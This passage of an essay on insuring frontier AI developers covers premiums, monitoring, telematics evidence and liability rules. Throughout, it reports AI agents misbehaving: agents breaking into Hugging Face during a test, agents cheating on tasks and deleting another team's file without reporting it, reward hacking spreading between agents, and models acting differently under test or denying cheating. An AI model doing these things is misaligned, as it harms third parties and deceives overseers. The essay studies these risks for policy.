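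An insurer can underestimate a risk for years before it has to pay a claim, which weakens Weil's argument. If a developer has a 1 percent chance of a serious accident each year, a lenient insurer has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without a claim, and its managers may collect premiums and bonuses the whole time. Competition would reward this leniency, as it would for verifiers. Fear of losing customers has already kept many cyber insurers from using more accurate but more intrusive assessments. Weil's argument is much stronger for losses that happen every year or two, since those would quickly expose an insurer that charged too little.

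Weil accepts that insurers would have little more reason than a paid auditor to study the worst catastrophes. An insurer that sold a $500 million policy would pay only 1 percent of the cost of a $50 billion accident. Weil would add public oversight for those risks, require insurers to disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also suggests making all frontier developers share any damages that the responsible one couldn't pay, as American nuclear operators do after a reactor accident. Developers would then have a financial reason to examine one another's safety work, and they would understand it better than an insurer would.

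He also argues that mostly the same precautions, such as secure containment and close monitoring of agents, prevent both ordinary losses and disasters. The Hugging Face break-in supports his argument, because a similar failure could let a more dangerous model escape. The overlap is probably smaller for a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, and an insurer would learn very little about that risk from years of claims over leaked data or bad advice.

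Weil responds to the objection that insurers lack data by arguing that they can charge more when a risk is hard to judge. They insured satellites before there was any record of losses. He calls the extra charge a tax on opacity, since a developer could reduce it by letting the insurer see more. This would give developers a reason to open their records to insurers, which the state laws mostly don't require. But it rewards only what a developer can show, and searching for unknown failures leaves few records, so it would do little to encourage that search.

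## Could insurers monitor AI developers continuously?

Car insurers used to know a driver's age, address and accident record but not how hard the driver braked. Many now offer telematics, in which a plug-in device, a phone app or the car itself sends the insurer data on how, when and where someone drives. According to Checkbook's *Should You Let Your Insurer Invade Your Privacy*, drivers the insurer judges safe may save up to 30 or 40 percent, while others save nothing. Similar continuous data from an AI developer would let an insurer adjust premiums without relying on a yearly questionnaire.

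### What happened when insurers watched people drive

*Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2021) studied the first major American programme for monitoring insured drivers, using data on more than a million customers of one insurer in 22 states between 2012 and 2016. The insurer invited new customers to plug a device into their cars for up to six months. The device recorded mileage, speed, harsh braking and night driving, and could beep when a driver worsened their score. Customers received an average discount of 4.6 percent for joining, then a discount or surcharge at renewal that depended on the score.

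Monitored drivers made fewer claims than other customers, partly because they drove more safely while the device was in the car and partly because safer drivers were more likely to join. Because the monitoring was temporary, Jin and Vasserman could separate the two effects by comparing each driver's claims during monitoring with the same driver's claims afterwards, adjusting for any change over the same period among customers who never joined. Monitoring for a full six months reduced claims by about 30 percent. Safer driving during monitoring explained 64 percent of the gap between the two groups, and safer drivers' greater likelihood of joining explained the rest.

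Sorting helps an insurer set prices, but it doesn't prevent accidents. It could also mislead an AI insurer, because the developers most willing to share their data would probably be those that already tested carefully. A good record among them would not show that monitoring had made anyone safer.

Claims rose again once the monitoring ended, which suggests that an insurer would have to monitor a developer continuously to keep the benefit. The 30 percent figure also applies only to drivers who volunteered, and Jin and Vasserman caution that those who declined may have been less able to change how they drove.

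*Sensor Data, Privacy, and Behavioral Tracking* (Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu, 2017) studied daily driving instead of claims, in a programme that never raised premiums. After six months, drivers braked hard 21 percent less often than at the start and earned lasting discounts averaging 12 percent. They drove as far as before, although pay-per-mile cover might have changed that. Drivers improved more in states with higher premiums, so money probably mattered as well as the warnings and weekly emails they received.

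The fall in claims that Jin and Vasserman found is better evidence that monitoring prevents accidents than Soleymanian and colleagues' results. Soleymanian and colleagues could not see how people drove before the device was installed, and a driver might learn to avoid hard braking without becoming safer.

Only about 10 to 20 percent of drivers completed the monitoring programme in Jin and Vasserman's study, and they estimate that the average customer would have needed a $93 gain to accept monitoring. In theory, an insurer could treat anyone who refused as dangerous and charge them more, until nearly everyone joined. Competition prevented this, because customers who refused could buy cheap cover elsewhere. A frontier developer could also look for an insurer that monitors less, or insure itself through a captive.

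Compared with having no monitoring programme, customers gained an average of $11.60 a year and the insurer gained $7.90, while its competitors lost $6.20 because some of their safer customers left. The total gain was $13.30 per driver, about two thirds of it from safer driving. The insurer profited partly because only it knew the drivers' scores. NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) explains that forcing it to share them would have lowered premiums for monitored drivers but left insurers with much less reason to pay for monitoring. AI insurers would face the same trade-off, because pooling their data would help them all learn faster but give each less reason to collect any.

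### Nuclear inspectors

The industrial equivalent of telematics relies more on inspectors than on sensors. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that inspects US nuclear plants, sells only nuclear insurance and has nuclear engineers on its permanent staff. According to Trout, these engineers give each plant an Engineering Rating Factor, which adjusts its premium. An operator that lets its plant deteriorate can therefore expect to pay more even if it has had no accident.

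This system depended on a lot of government help. In the industry's early days nobody would insure a reactor, and Trout writes that the government had to push insurers to offer cover. According to a short essay by aashishreddy, the Price-Anderson Act then required operators to buy as much private insurance as they could get, which led insurers to form the pool. The act also made operators share the cost of a major accident, which is partly why they set up their own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations.

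The engineers' task is also manageable. The country has fewer than a hundred working reactors, a federal regulator inspects them too, and their designs change slowly. Physics limits how a reactor can fail, so an inspector who learns what to look for can use that knowledge for decades.

Trout says that critical safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than a factor of ten, "in no small part thanks to insurers". But the regulator and the operators' own institute were also working to improve safety, so the fall doesn't show how much the insurers contributed.

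Frontier AI has even fewer companies to inspect, but it lacks most of the other conditions. Its insurers have no shared pool and no equivalent of the nuclear regulator to check their ratings against, and the technology is far less stable. The essay suggests that insurers would first need standardised safety tests and a better understanding of how models work internally.

### An insurer owned by the developers

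Trout prefers a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its policyholders. Frontier developers would insure one another against catastrophes and pay premiums based on their risk and the scale of their activity. The mutual would monitor its members, set safety standards and fund research. He argues that mutuals have the best record of preventing losses, because the members understand the risk, put pressure on one another and keep the savings.

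Suppose five developers own equal shares of a mutual insurer that fully covers them, and one of them could take a precaution that would prevent $10 million of expected claims a year. If premiums don't depend on how careful each developer is, that developer saves $2 million through its share, and the other four save $8 million between them. The developer has less reason to take the precaution than it would without insurance, but the other four have a strong reason to insist on it.

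It is less certain that the members would insist. All five might prefer loose standards that let them release models quickly, especially if the worst accidents would cost far more than the mutual could pay. Trout replies that no single member would control the board, but the board could still adopt loose standards if the members all wanted them. They might also use strict safety conditions to hold back a smaller rival. American law exempts insurers from much of federal antitrust law but not from the ban on boycotts, so Trout says the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude a developer.

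A five-member mutual would also spread risk badly. A $10 billion claim would cost each member $2 billion, and if their models shared a flaw, several could have accidents at once. Trout accepts that pooling doesn't work very well for rare disasters, and supports a mutual mainly for the oversight it would provide.

The good record of mutuals may partly reflect the same sorting as in the car programme. Companies that already care about safety have more reason to join an insurer that will inspect them. A mutual that every frontier developer had to join might do less well.

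Trout doubts that developers would form one unless the government encouraged them. If they refused, he would have the government require them to carry catastrophe cover and make insurers provide it through a joint-underwriting company, a shared pool like American Nuclear Insurers. He expects this to bring higher premiums and a more hostile relationship between developers and insurers. But it would let outsiders with their own money at stake do the monitoring.

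### What a developer could send its insurer

Any insurer, whoever owned it, would need information more than once a year. A developer's computers already record much of what the insurer might want.

| Signal | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Usage logs | How many people and agents use each model, inside and outside the company | They measure activity more than care |
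| Incident logs | How often models break rules, and how quickly staff respond | A developer that looks harder finds more incidents |
| Safeguard uptime | The share of the time that filters and monitoring software are running | A filter can run all year and catch very little |
| Time between the end of training and release | Whether testers had days or months | A developer that tests during training needs less time afterwards |
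| The insurer's own tests | How each model behaves | A model may behave differently in real use |

Safeguard uptime is probably the easiest of these to use in a contract. A monitor that runs 99.9 percent of the time is still off for nearly nine hours a year, which could be long enough for a fast-moving group of agents to cause serious damage. The policy could exclude harm done by any agent that was running while its monitor was off, which would give the developer a good reason to pause its agents whenever the monitor failed.

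However, the developer would control most of these records. The car insurer supplied its own device, but an AI insurer would get its logs from the company it was trying to check. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) questions whether Anthropic's terms for outside evaluators will produce meaningful oversight, and the same doubt applies to data that a developer selects for its insurer. Tests that the insurer runs itself avoid much of this problem.

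### Measuring behaviour instead of effort

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, has shown how an outsider might monitor AI developers continuously. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models, and Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

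In Gray Swan's tests across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each in 4.1 percent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent. Gray Swan could measure these rates without knowing how many safety researchers each company employed or how hard they had worked.

A discount for good behavior in the insurer's secret tests partly addresses the multitask problem, because it also rewards developers for searching for unknown failures, as long as some of the failures they prevent would have shown up in those tests.

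The scores are too imprecise to justify small adjustments to premiums. For Claude Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent, so a discount for moving from 5 percent to 4 percent would mostly reward luck. An insurer could still reasonably distinguish a model that cheats in 4 percent of runs from one that cheats in half of them.

An insurer would also have to price each model separately. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models also rank differently depending on the risk. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting prompt injection, a risk that cheating rates provide little information about.

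Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and follows a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. An insurer that based premiums on the tracker might want to pay for the tests instead.

### What the tests would miss

The biggest gap in this monitoring is rare failures. If an insurer runs a model 1,000 times and it never does anything dangerous, the insurer can conclude only that the failure rate is probably below about 0.3 percent. A model that fails once in 100,000 runs has about a 1 percent chance of failing during that test, but it would fail about 100 times a day if the developer's customers started ten million runs daily.

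Testing agents one at a time can also give a false picture of how they act together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate cheat, and 94 percent cheated when they saw that the cheat was accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. An insurer would have to test groups of agents as well, particularly since developers run large groups internally.

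Models may also behave differently if they realise they are being tested. A test could then understate the risk, if the model hides behaviour it would show elsewhere, or overstate it, if the model treats the consequences as imaginary. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that an agent took real actions during a 2026 test by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that researchers did not yet know how far it had believed the scenario was fictional.

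Cheating is also hard to detect. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read agents' reasoning and actions in its own cyber tests, and warns that the cheating rates it found are lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. Asking the agents would not solve the problem, since models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time when AISI asked whether they had cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

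Finally, a test of a released model doesn't measure how well the developer contains its models. OpenAI had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's test less than five months after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its newer models may well be better behaved, but OpenAI had switched off the guardrails on the models involved in the break-in, and an insurer can learn little from a public score about what a company does internally with models whose guardrails are off.

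### Secrets, privacy and lawsuits

A developer could protect many of its trade secrets by sending the insurer only totals, such as the number of blocked requests or the hours for which a monitor was off. This would also protect users, whose conversations may contain medical or business secrets. Totals might be enough to set a premium, but an insurer investigating a serious incident would need to know what the model did, which could require reading some users' conversations.

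The risk that monitoring data will be used in lawsuits is harder to deal with. In the car programme, monitoring data did not affect how the insurer handled a claim. An AI insurer could promise the same, but its promise would not bind an injured person's lawyer, who could ask a court to order the developer to hand over its logs. A developer that expected this might record less.

Lawmakers could keep such logs out of court, but under a negligence rule, victims would lose evidence they need. Strict liability would reduce this conflict because developers would have less to lose from keeping frank records.

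Monitoring can also create legal risk for the insurer. Trout notes that insurers who take on serious safety work for their policyholders can be held liable for it, which discourages them from doing it. An insurer with live access to a developer's incident logs might be sued alongside the developer if it overlooked an obvious warning.

### Linking signals to losses

Telematics works because insurers can connect driving with claims. Jin and Vasserman's data included more than 10,000 claims by monitored drivers. Drivers whose scores were one standard deviation worse than average made 29 percent more claims after monitoring, so the insurer knew roughly what a bad score would cost it. Nobody knows how much a lower cheating rate reduces a frontier developer's expected liability.

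A score would also go out of date quickly. Gray Swan listed three new Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November 2026, so the insurer would have to test each release and adjust the premium during the year. The insurer might learn more from a developer's record over many releases, such as how quickly the developer fixes problems that outsiders find.

Reports of smaller incidents could help insurers monitor developers. In *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, the project Reward Hacking in the Wild collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, 121 of which its automated classifier rates as severe. But nobody has verified these reports, and a popular agent will attract more complaints than an obscure one even if the popular agent is safer.

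For disasters, insurers would have to use hypothetical losses. Carpenter (2026) notes in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers could price each scenario twice, for example with and without software that shuts down a runaway agent within a minute. The difference would give them a basis for a discount, though it would rest on expert judgement. If insurers' estimates varied widely, a developer would have good reason to doubt that the discount reflected the safeguard's real value.

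### Businesses that run AI systems

Continuous monitoring suits businesses that use AI much better than it suits AI developers. An insurer covering 5,000 companies that run similar customer-service agents, each with a 2 percent yearly chance of a claim, would see about 100 claims a year. It could soon start to learn whether companies using one model had more claims than those using another, or whether requiring a person to approve refunds prevented losses.

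These businesses also control precautions that an insurer can check. They choose which model to use, which files it can delete and how much money it can spend. The insurer could verify these settings automatically, much as cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems. The agent in Gray Swan's test could not have deleted another team's file if it had lacked permission.

Premiums for these businesses could influence developers indirectly. If companies paid more to insure an agent built on a model that often cheated, some would switch to a safer model, and the original developer would lose sales. Insurers would not need access to the developer's internal operations for this to work. But this arrangement would reward developers only for preventing harm that their customers' insurers pay for. Hugging Face's losses came from an internal test at OpenAI, and no customer's premium would have reflected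 that risk.

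## Do premiums rise with the scale and speed of deployment?

A developer that deploys its models more widely can cause more harm, even if it tests each one just as carefully. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) showed that the two rules treat this kind of risk very differently.

His main example is driving. Even careful drivers sometimes hit pedestrians. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for these accidents, so the danger to pedestrians doesn't affect how often the driver goes out. Under strict liability, the driver pays for every accident, and so makes a trip only if it is worth more than the expected damages.

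If a driver makes *y* trips and taking care *x* results in expected harm *l*(*x*) per trip, total expected harm is *y* × *l*(*x*). Suppose a careful driver causes $3 of expected harm per trip. Society does best if the driver skips every trip worth less than $3. Strict liability leads the driver to skip those trips because each one would cost the driver $3 in expected damages. Under negligence, the driver also makes the trips worth $1 or $2.

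Businesses pass the cost of liability on to customers. If careful taxi firms owe nothing for the pedestrians they injure, their fares leave out that harm, and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected harm per ride and demand falls. Similarly, a strictly liable AI developer would have reason to charge more for uses that are likely to hurt strangers.

Courts could in theory include mileage in the standard of care, but they would have to decide how far each person ought to drive. Similarly, a court could decide whether a developer tested a model for long enough much more easily than whether it should have served 50 million people instead of 100 million. Shavell adds that negligence gives too little incentive for anything the standard leaves out, including research into safety technology.

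Strict liability may not apply to AI, though. Courts generally impose it only on activities that are both dangerous and uncommon, according to *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018). Few companies train frontier models, but many people use them, so a court that focused on use might decide that AI is too common for strict liability.

### Charging for activity when care is hidden

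In his 2000 article, Shavell argued that full cover can restrain activity even if the insurer knows nothing about care. The premium has to pay for all the harm the insurer expects, so it rises with the miles someone drives or the gallons of oil a company ships. He thought insurers could usually observe these quantities more easily than care.

He didn't conclude that the law should require full cover. Suppose a driver with few assets makes 100 careful trips, each causing $3 of expected harm. Compulsory full cover leaves the driver with no financial reason to be careful, and the expected harm per trip rises to $5. The insurer charges $5 a trip, so the driver makes fewer trips, but total expected harm falls below the original $300 only if the driver makes fewer than 60.

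Shavell also noted that the effect is weaker under negligence, because the premium then covers only harm for which courts are likely to hold the driver liable.

### Paying by the year or by the mile

Most car insurers have charged very little extra for driving more. In 1968 the economist William Vickrey complained that the way they set premiums "fails miserably to bring home to the automobile user the costs he imposes". *Per-Mile Premiums for Auto Insurance* (Edlin, 2002) found much the same problem. State Farm, a large American insurer, gave a 15 percent discount to people who expected to drive less than 7,500 miles a year, although drivers below that limit averaged 72 percent fewer miles than those above it (3,600 compared with 13,000).

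Under a per-mile policy, someone who drives *m* miles pays *m* × *p*, where the rate *p* can still depend on age, accident record and area. Edlin estimated that if all American drivers paid this way, they would drive about 9 percent less, and insured accident costs would fall by $14 billion to $17 billion a year. Accident insurance cost roughly $100 billion a year at the time, so accident costs would fall by a larger percentage than driving.

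The reason is that many accidents involve two cars. In Edlin's model, a driver's expected accident cost is

*c*₁*m* + *c*₂*mD*,

where *D* is the density of traffic, *c*₁ reflects the risk of crashing alone and *c*₂ the risk of colliding with someone else. If everybody drives twice as far, the cost of single-car accidents doubles and the cost of two-car accidents quadruples. Edlin and Karaca Mandic (2006), in *The Accident Externality from Driving*, estimated that one more typical driver in California adds $1,725 to $3,239 a year to other drivers' insurance costs, although the effect is small in states with little traffic.

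AI agents may also make one another more dangerous, as Vaid's experiments on the spread of cheating suggest. Doubling the number of agents that work together could therefore more than double the expected harm.

Edlin's figures come from a simulation, and he warns that estimates of how drivers respond to prices are highly uncertain. Next 10's *Auto Insurance Rates* (2019) cites a similar projection for California, in which drivers cover 8 percent fewer miles and 64 percent of households pay less. Telematics that scored only driving style did not reduce mileage in Soleymanian and colleagues' study.

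Insurers had little reason to switch to per-mile premiums. Edlin estimated that one company and its customers would gain about $31 per car each year, while society as a whole would gain at least $58, because other insurers would also have fewer accidents to pay for. The company would also have to pay for checking odometers. An AI insurer would likewise gain little from restraining deployment if most of the harm exceeded its policy limit.

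Insurers have charged taxis and buses either per mile or per $100 of fares. Fares are a reasonable substitute for miles because a taxi earns its money by driving.

### What AI premiums depend on

Insurance Thought Leadership reports that technology companies can buy standard errors and omissions cover with an AI clause added. Insurers base the premium on revenue, headcount, industry and past claims, the same factors they would use for payroll software. A frontier developer's policy is large enough to negotiate separately, but revenue is still an obvious starting point because accountants already audit it.

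Unlike a taxi firm, an AI developer can take on much more risk without earning more. A free user can follow dangerous medical advice or get help with a scam as easily as a paying one. Revenue also stays the same if a developer halves its price and customers use the model twice as much.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run a copy. These developers earn nothing from most of the copies and can't count or recall them. They might face claims for years, although it is unclear how often courts would hold a developer responsible for what strangers did with its model.

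Developers also use models heavily inside the company before selling access to them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an OpenAI test, not serving customers. In December 2026, Anthropic published charts that included three unreleased models from August, September and November, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site 机器之心. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. A premium based on sales would not reflect any internal use of these three models.

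Two customers with the same subscription can also pose very different risks. One might ask a chatbot a few questions a day, while the other leaves an agent running all night with access to company files. That agent can do damage before anyone checks its work.

Releasing models more often adds risk because each new model may have failures that testers missed. Suppose every release has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a serious accident. A developer that releases two models a year has about a 0.4 percent chance of an accident that year, and one that releases six has about a 1.2 percent chance, even if they earn the same revenue. The gap is larger if the faster developer also spends less time testing each model.

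### Two developers with the same revenue

Suppose two developers each earn $20 billion a year. Their insurer expects $2 of claims for every thousand hours that people chat with a model, and $20 for every thousand hours that an agent works unsupervised. (These figures are illustrative.)

| Kind of use | Developer A: hours a year | Developer A: expected claims | Developer B: hours a year | Developer B: expected claims |
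|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid chat | 4 billion | $8m | 2 billion | $4m |
| Free chat | 1 billion | $2m | 10 billion | $20m |
| Customers' agents | 250 million | $5m | 1 billion | $20m |
| Agents inside the company | 50 million | $1m | 500 million | $10m |
| Total | | $16m | | $54m |

If the insurer charges by revenue, each developer pays $35 million, before expenses. Developer A pays more than twice its expected claims, and Developer B pays about two thirds of its own. If B doubled its internal use of agents, its expected claims would rise by $10 million and its premium would stay the same. If B instead raised its prices by 10 percent and lost no customers, its premium would rise by $3.5 million, even though its models would be no more dangerous.

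Developer A would have good reason to insure itself or find an insurer that charged by the hour. The first insurer would then have to charge B the full $54 million. *Selection and Unraveling in Automobile Insurance* explores whether per-mile policies could disrupt the car insurance market. Competition might therefore push AI insurers to measure use better, but only if at least one of them could measure it reliably.

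### Can an insurer count the use of AI?

One possible measure is the GPU-hour, an hour of work by one AI chip. To verify a slowdown in AI development, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* that AI companies log all their computing in GPU-hours, with separate categories for research, customers' use, internal use and monitoring. They think companies could cheat the basic version too easily, but that further checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough for an insurer, whose estimate of the expected claims per hour would probably be much less precise.

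A premium based on GPU-hours would not count the use of open-weight copies on other people's computers. As models became more efficient, they could also do a larger amount of risky work in fewer GPU-hours. If the insurer charged for every GPU-hour, developers would pay more for running software that monitors their agents, so the insurer should exclude monitoring from the bill.

Anthropic has started to publish related information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company can oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power.

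Without such records, outsiders can misjudge even a developer's scale. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people generally overestimate the computing power used to train Claude models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An insurance surcharge on models above 10^26 operations, the threshold in the state laws, would have missed most of that year's Claude models. Anthropic now recommends a threshold a tenth as high, IT之家 reports.

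Even people who study developers' computing power closely had overestimated it. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), said he had put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3 × 10^26 operations. After Anthropic's disclosure, he halved his estimate of the chips involved, from the equivalent of about 50,000 to 25,000. Epoch AI had already labelled its own estimates of developers' computing power as unusually tentative in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

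These errors make Shavell's assumption less secure for AI, though they don't prove that an insurer would misjudge how widely people use a model, because training and deployment are different. An odometer shows how far someone drove, and a shipping record shows how much oil a company moved, but an AI insurer would need the developer's own logs to measure use.

### Could premiums slow the race?

Trout argues that even premiums based only on a company's size, industry and scale of deployment would help slow the race between developers, because they make developers pay now for damage they might cause later. An optimistic founder may ignore a 1 percent chance of a $5 billion claim, but not a $50 million premium to insure against it.

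This argument is most persuasive when applied to developers that underestimate their risks or couldn't pay for the harm they might cause. For any other developer under strict liability, a fair premium would only replace expected damages that the developer already counted as a cost. Trout's argument also requires insurers to measure deployment itself. If they used revenue instead, Developer B could expand its free service and internal use without paying a higher premium.

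Yearly premiums may also lag behind increases in capability. An insurer that set a price in January would not have known about Anthropic's November model. Capability can also rise without any improvement in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost equally well at that stage but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. An insurer that priced models by their pretraining results would have charged about the same for all three.

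The insurer could collect an estimated premium and adjust it at the end of the year according to actual use. It could also charge for each release, but developers might then combine several changes into one large release or describe a new model as an update. The speed of progress is also hard to measure directly. According to Radar Digital, METR estimated that OpenAI's results on text prediction had improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while its models' measured capabilities had not accelerated as much.

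More basically, developers can't buy enough cover for the premium to matter much. Most insurers wouldn't sell a catastrophe policy much larger than $500 million. Even at 10 percent of the limit, the premium on that policy would be $50 million a year, less than one day's revenue for a developer earning $20 billion a year. Trout puts typical premiums for ordinary technology errors and omissions cover at 0.3 to 3 percent of the limit, or $1.5 million to $15 million for a $500 million policy. He also notes that insurers competing in a new market may underprice their policies to win customers and gather claims data.

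Suppose the developer could earn an extra $300 million by releasing a model a month early. It would still gain if the insurer responded by doubling the developer's $50 million premium. If wider deployment raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion accident from 1 percent to 2 percent, expected harm would rise by $500 million a year, but doubling the premium would cost the developer only $50 million.

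A charge for a particular activity could have more effect than the total premium. In the two-developer example, an unsupervised agent costs 2 cents an hour to insure, too little to influence many decisions. But if the insurer judged agents with internet access and no guardrails to be a thousand times riskier, it would charge $20 an hour for each. Running a thousand of them for a day would then add $480,000 to the premium, giving the developer a reason to use fewer agents or cut off their internet access.

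## What if nobody knows what standard of care a court will apply?

Under negligence, whether a developer has to pay for an accident depends on what a court thinks a reasonable developer would have done. Courts have so far said very little about frontier AI, so an insurer could count every agent a developer runs and still not know which accidents the developer would be liable for.

Safety practice changes faster than courts decide cases. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had yet promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. By mid-November both had made such arrangements. A jury hearing the case in 2029 ought to judge OpenAI by what was reasonable in July 2026, but the jurors would know how the test ended and which precautions companies adopted afterwards.

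It is also unclear whom a developer has to protect. A negligence claim succeeds only if the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Courts readily find such a duty when someone physically injures a stranger, but are more reluctant when the stranger has lost only money. The break-in did no known physical damage. Courts may also hesitate to blame a developer for harm that resulted from a user's own choices.

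### Where the lawsuits stand

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under state unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state wants a court to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits it made from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The Attorney General calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

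OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. That argument could help OpenAI in a negligence case, because courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of what is reasonable. But the evidence wouldn't be conclusive, since a whole industry can be careless.

Even if California won, Hugging Face and insurers might not learn what a negligence court would require. A judge could find OpenAI's public statements misleading without deciding how closely its staff should have watched the test. OpenAI might also have to pay a large sum without help from its insurers if the court ordered it to give up profits rather than pay damages.

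Four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX four days earlier under the same unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists several third parties affected by the companies' agents, including the University of New Mexico's digital library, an Australian government health database and the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want a court order rather than compensation, so their case may not settle what a developer owes these third parties.

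The lawsuits over chatbots are more likely to produce rulings that insurers can use, because many of the plaintiffs are injured people or their families. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The plaintiffs say ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 coordinated cases by December. The families do not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

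The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April a federal judge let a case continue about a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge decided whether the case could go ahead while the family had a separate suit in state court. He did not rule on how careful OpenAI should have been.

Nine other states have sued OpenAI, Florida in June and eight more on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims, and Iowa has a separate claim about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Nine state courts will consider many of the same claims in parallel, and they may disagree.

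### Too much care or too little

If everyone knew the standard of care and courts applied it perfectly, a developer would have reason to meet it exactly. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) is the usual reference on what happens when companies have to guess the standard. An earlier working paper, *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), sets out the mathematics and finds two opposing effects. A careless company may escape liability, which gives it less reason to be careful. But extra care also lowers the chance that a court will find the company liable, which can give it reason to take more care than the accident risk justifies.

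Let *q*(*x*) be the chance that a court blames a developer that spent *x* on care, once an accident has happened. As before, *p*(*x*) is the chance of the accident and *h* is the harm. An uninsured developer's expected cost is *x* + *p*(*x*)*q*(*x*)*h*. At the best level of care for society, another dollar of care changes that cost by

1 − *q*(*x*) − |*q*′(*x*)|*p*(*x*)*h*.

If the result is positive, the developer saves money by taking less care than is best for society, and if it is negative, by taking more. The 1 − *q* is there because the developer gains nothing from preventing an accident it would not have paid for. The last part is the expected liability the developer avoids because taking more care makes a court less likely to blame it.

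Calfee and Craswell show that companies may take too much care even when courts are equally likely to set the standard too high or too low. Companies are most likely to take too little care when the best precautions remove nearly all of the risk, because little expected liability is then left to avoid.

Suppose a developer can spend nothing, $4 million or $8 million a year on containing its experiments, and the yearly chance of a $100 million accident is then 10, 5 or 4 percent. Demanding courts would find it negligent in 100, 90 or 10 percent of accidents at those levels of spending. Erratic courts would do so in 50, 40 or 35 percent. (All these figures are illustrative.)

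| Yearly spending on care | Expected harm | Care plus harm | Developer's expected cost, demanding courts | Developer's expected cost, erratic courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $10m | $10m | $10.0m | $5.0m |
| $4m | $5m | $9m | $8.5m | $6.0m |
| $8m | $4m | $12m | $8.4m | $9.4m |

Spending $4 million on safety is best for society. With demanding courts, an uninsured developer spends $8 million, though it only slightly prefers this to spending less. The second $4 million prevents only $1 million of expected harm, but it makes the developer much less likely to be found liable. With erratic courts, the developer spends nothing, because even then it would escape liability for half of its accidents.

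A demanding court can have this effect only if it notices the extra care. Searching harder for unknown failures barely lowers *q*, because a court can hardly see the extra effort. The last part of the formula is then close to zero, and the rest favours too little care. A developer could therefore spend too much on precautions that look good in court and too little on searching.

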